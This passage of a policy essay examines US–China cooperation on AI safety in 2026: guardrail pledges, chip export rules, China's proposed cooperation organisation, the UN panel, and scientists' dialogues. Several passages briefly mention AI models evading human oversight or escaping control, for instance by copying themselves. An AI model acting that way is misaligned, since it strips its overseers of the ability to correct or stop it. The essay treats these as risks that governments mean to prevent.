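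He went further at the White House the next day, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The plan was a change, since he had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but he gave no details or date. He was also under pressure at home after a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace his cyber director. The outages may explain his new interest in guardrails just as well as anything Xi said.

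Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Trump administration wants to narrow the summit to its own economic priorities, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), so any progress on AI is more likely to come from a private meeting between the two leaders than from a G20 text.

### Chips and global rules

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

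China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* presents Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump as an attempt to slow the dispute. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but this was due to end later in November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

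At the APEC summit, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. This doesn't strictly contradict his plan for guardrails, since two countries can agree on guardrails without accepting global rules. But it rules out much of what China wants. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

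The chip dispute did not stop the leaders from meeting or talking about AI risks. This suggests the two governments can keep a narrow conversation going while they compete. It was not a difficult test, however, because nothing they agreed to in Shenzhen required either government to trust the other.

Their results by late November 2026 were almost all at the first of the four steps.

| Step | Result between the United States and China |
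|---|---|
| Joint statement | The nuclear promise of 2024 and the matching texts of September 2026 |
| Shared safety standard | None published; Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices |
| Joint research programme | No joint government fund for AI safety |
| Shared academic compute | None; American rules restrict remote access to advanced chips |

The incident channel falls between the table's categories of statement and shared standard. It goes further than a statement because it needs staff and equipment, and because a government that ignored an alert would clearly have broken its word. But it is not yet a shared standard, because the governments have not published an agreed procedure for using it. They could create one fairly easily by defining a few kinds of incident and a deadline for reporting each.

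The last row will probably be the hardest to change. A shared computing centre open to Chinese academics would give them remote access to advanced chips, which the November rules are designed to prevent. The American government would have to make an exception for safety research and then check that nobody used the centre for other work.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It was meant to help countries coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to give developing countries more access to AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, and others have joined since.

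The organisation responds to a gap in participation. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, had taken part in none. Their governments have little reason to care about rules for frontier models if they can't get computers or train engineers, so an organisation that offers both could attract countries the safety institutes have not reached.

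American officials may reasonably suspect that the organisation will also promote Chinese technology. A country that trains its engineers in Shanghai and adopts Chinese standards may find it easier to buy Chinese chips and models. Western governments and companies gain similar advantages from the standards they help write, so this is not a reason to dismiss the organisation. But the suspicion makes American membership very unlikely, and Trump's speech against global regulation makes it even less likely.

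The number of signatories is a poor guide to the organisation's importance, since 91 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration without taking on any real duty. What members must pay, and whether they can lose their vote for not paying, as at CERN, would be a better guide. If China provides most of the budget, the organisation could still do useful work, but members would lose little by ignoring it, and China would have most of the influence over what it does.

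Its programmes will also show which step it has reached. If it only held annual meetings, it would have gone no further than joint statements. If it paid for computing time and published how many hours each country's researchers received, it would be doing more for poorer countries than most existing schemes. To address frontier safety, it would also need measures such as tests that Chinese developers had to pass before members bought their models.

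### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United States and China found some early common ground at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI skills. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, and countries would have to do little to follow them.

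In August 2025 the General Assembly created two new bodies, also without a vote. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from one country. Members include Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI.

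The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and other groups. The resolution set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, and the panel is to present its summary at each. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its chairs summarise the discussion, and governments are then meant to look for common positions in time for a United Nations review of digital policy in 2027.

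The United States had turned against the panel by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while China and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the United Nations' mandate and competence. The panel still includes American scientists because its members do not represent governments.

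The objection has some merit. The General Assembly must approve the panel's members, so some may be chosen for political balance, and the International AI Safety Report already reviews much of the same evidence. But the panel cannot tell any government what to do, so it is hard to see how it could regulate American companies. Its wider membership may also make its findings easier to accept in countries that see the safety report as a project of rich governments.

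The ban on military subjects limits what the panel can contribute to the American–Chinese talks. The panel can examine whether AI agents are likely to escape human control, but not what happens when an army uses them. The most dangerous misunderstandings between the two countries could involve both questions.

### What officials took from the scientists' dialogues

The scientists had agreed on much more than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised with the help of the non-profit Safe AI Forum, have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They attend as individuals, so they can support a text without a ministry's approval.

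| Meeting | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Set "red lines", including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for AI emergencies and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Make red lines specific enough for others to verify |

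Officials have taken up some similar ideas. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul recognised that a model might evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself. The 2026 incident channel resembles the emergency planning that the scientists wanted in Venice. Governments have not adopted the more expensive proposals, and none is known to have required its developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

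The resemblance doesn't prove that the scientists influenced anyone. British officials were already worried about models escaping control before the Beijing meeting, and the OpenAI incidents gave both governments a much more immediate reason to want a channel. The scientists' influence is easier to see in the roles they took than in the texts. Bengio went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, and Yao helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies that acts as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. When officials ask these scientists for advice, the scientists bring proposals that their peers on the other side have already examined.

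Agreement at an unofficial meeting is also limited evidence of what governments will accept. The organisers invite people who are worried about AI, so it is not very surprising that they agree. An official who has to worry about losing a war or an election may accept every scientific claim in the text and still refuse to sign.

### Narrow dangers and the problem of verification

Neither the United States nor China benefits if terrorists use an AI model to make a biological weapon, or if one country mistakes a runaway program for an attack by the other. Advocates of narrow cooperation start with these dangers because each government has its own reasons to prevent them. A warning about an accident can help even if the sender is dishonest about everything else, as long as the recipient can check the warning against its own networks. Such cooperation doesn't require either side to slow its AI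 development or reveal a model.

Small successes may also make the next talks easier. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said of farm trade that both sides might want to pick something relatively easy because early results could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Farm purchases are a better first step than AI promises in one respect, because anyone can check how many soybeans were bought.

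Critics reply that talks without verification do not reduce the main danger. If each side fears that the other will gain a decisive lead, each has a reason to keep racing, whatever its leaders say about human control. The promise on military decisions is especially hard to check, because any record of a person approving a strike would be in the other side's secret systems, and a person who approves hundreds of computer recommendations an hour may not be making real decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on machine recommendations.

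Both arguments are right about different problems. An incident channel needs a definition, staff and some practice, but little verification, because it shares information that both sides want. A limit on training or on autonomous weapons would achieve little without a way to check compliance. Governments may mistake a successful incident channel for progress towards such limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and the 2026 talks give little reason to disagree.

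The governments also want different things from cooperation. Bessent sees it as a way to manage risks while the United States stays ahead, and he has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in this lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If Chan is right, American interest in the dialogue could fade should Chinese developers catch up, even though the risk of a misunderstanding would then be at least as great.

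Chinese officials describe a broader purpose. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries should promote AI's development as well as its governance, so that it serves "the progress of human civilisation". On this view, chip restrictions are a failure to cooperate. China also has an interest in making this argument, since a safety dialogue that included technology access would help its companies catch up. American officials are therefore likely to resist a wider agenda, and Chinese officials may see a narrow one as a way to discuss China's behaviour without addressing American export controls.

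A joint test of a public model would be a reasonable next step between these positions. American and Chinese evaluators could repeat one of the safety institutes' exercises of 2024 and 2025 and compare their results. The test would expose few secrets and would not require chip exports, and each side could see whether the other had done its part. Trade negotiators generally do not know how to test a model, but if the officials who attend Bessent's planned exchange on testing do, it could lead to a joint test quite quickly.
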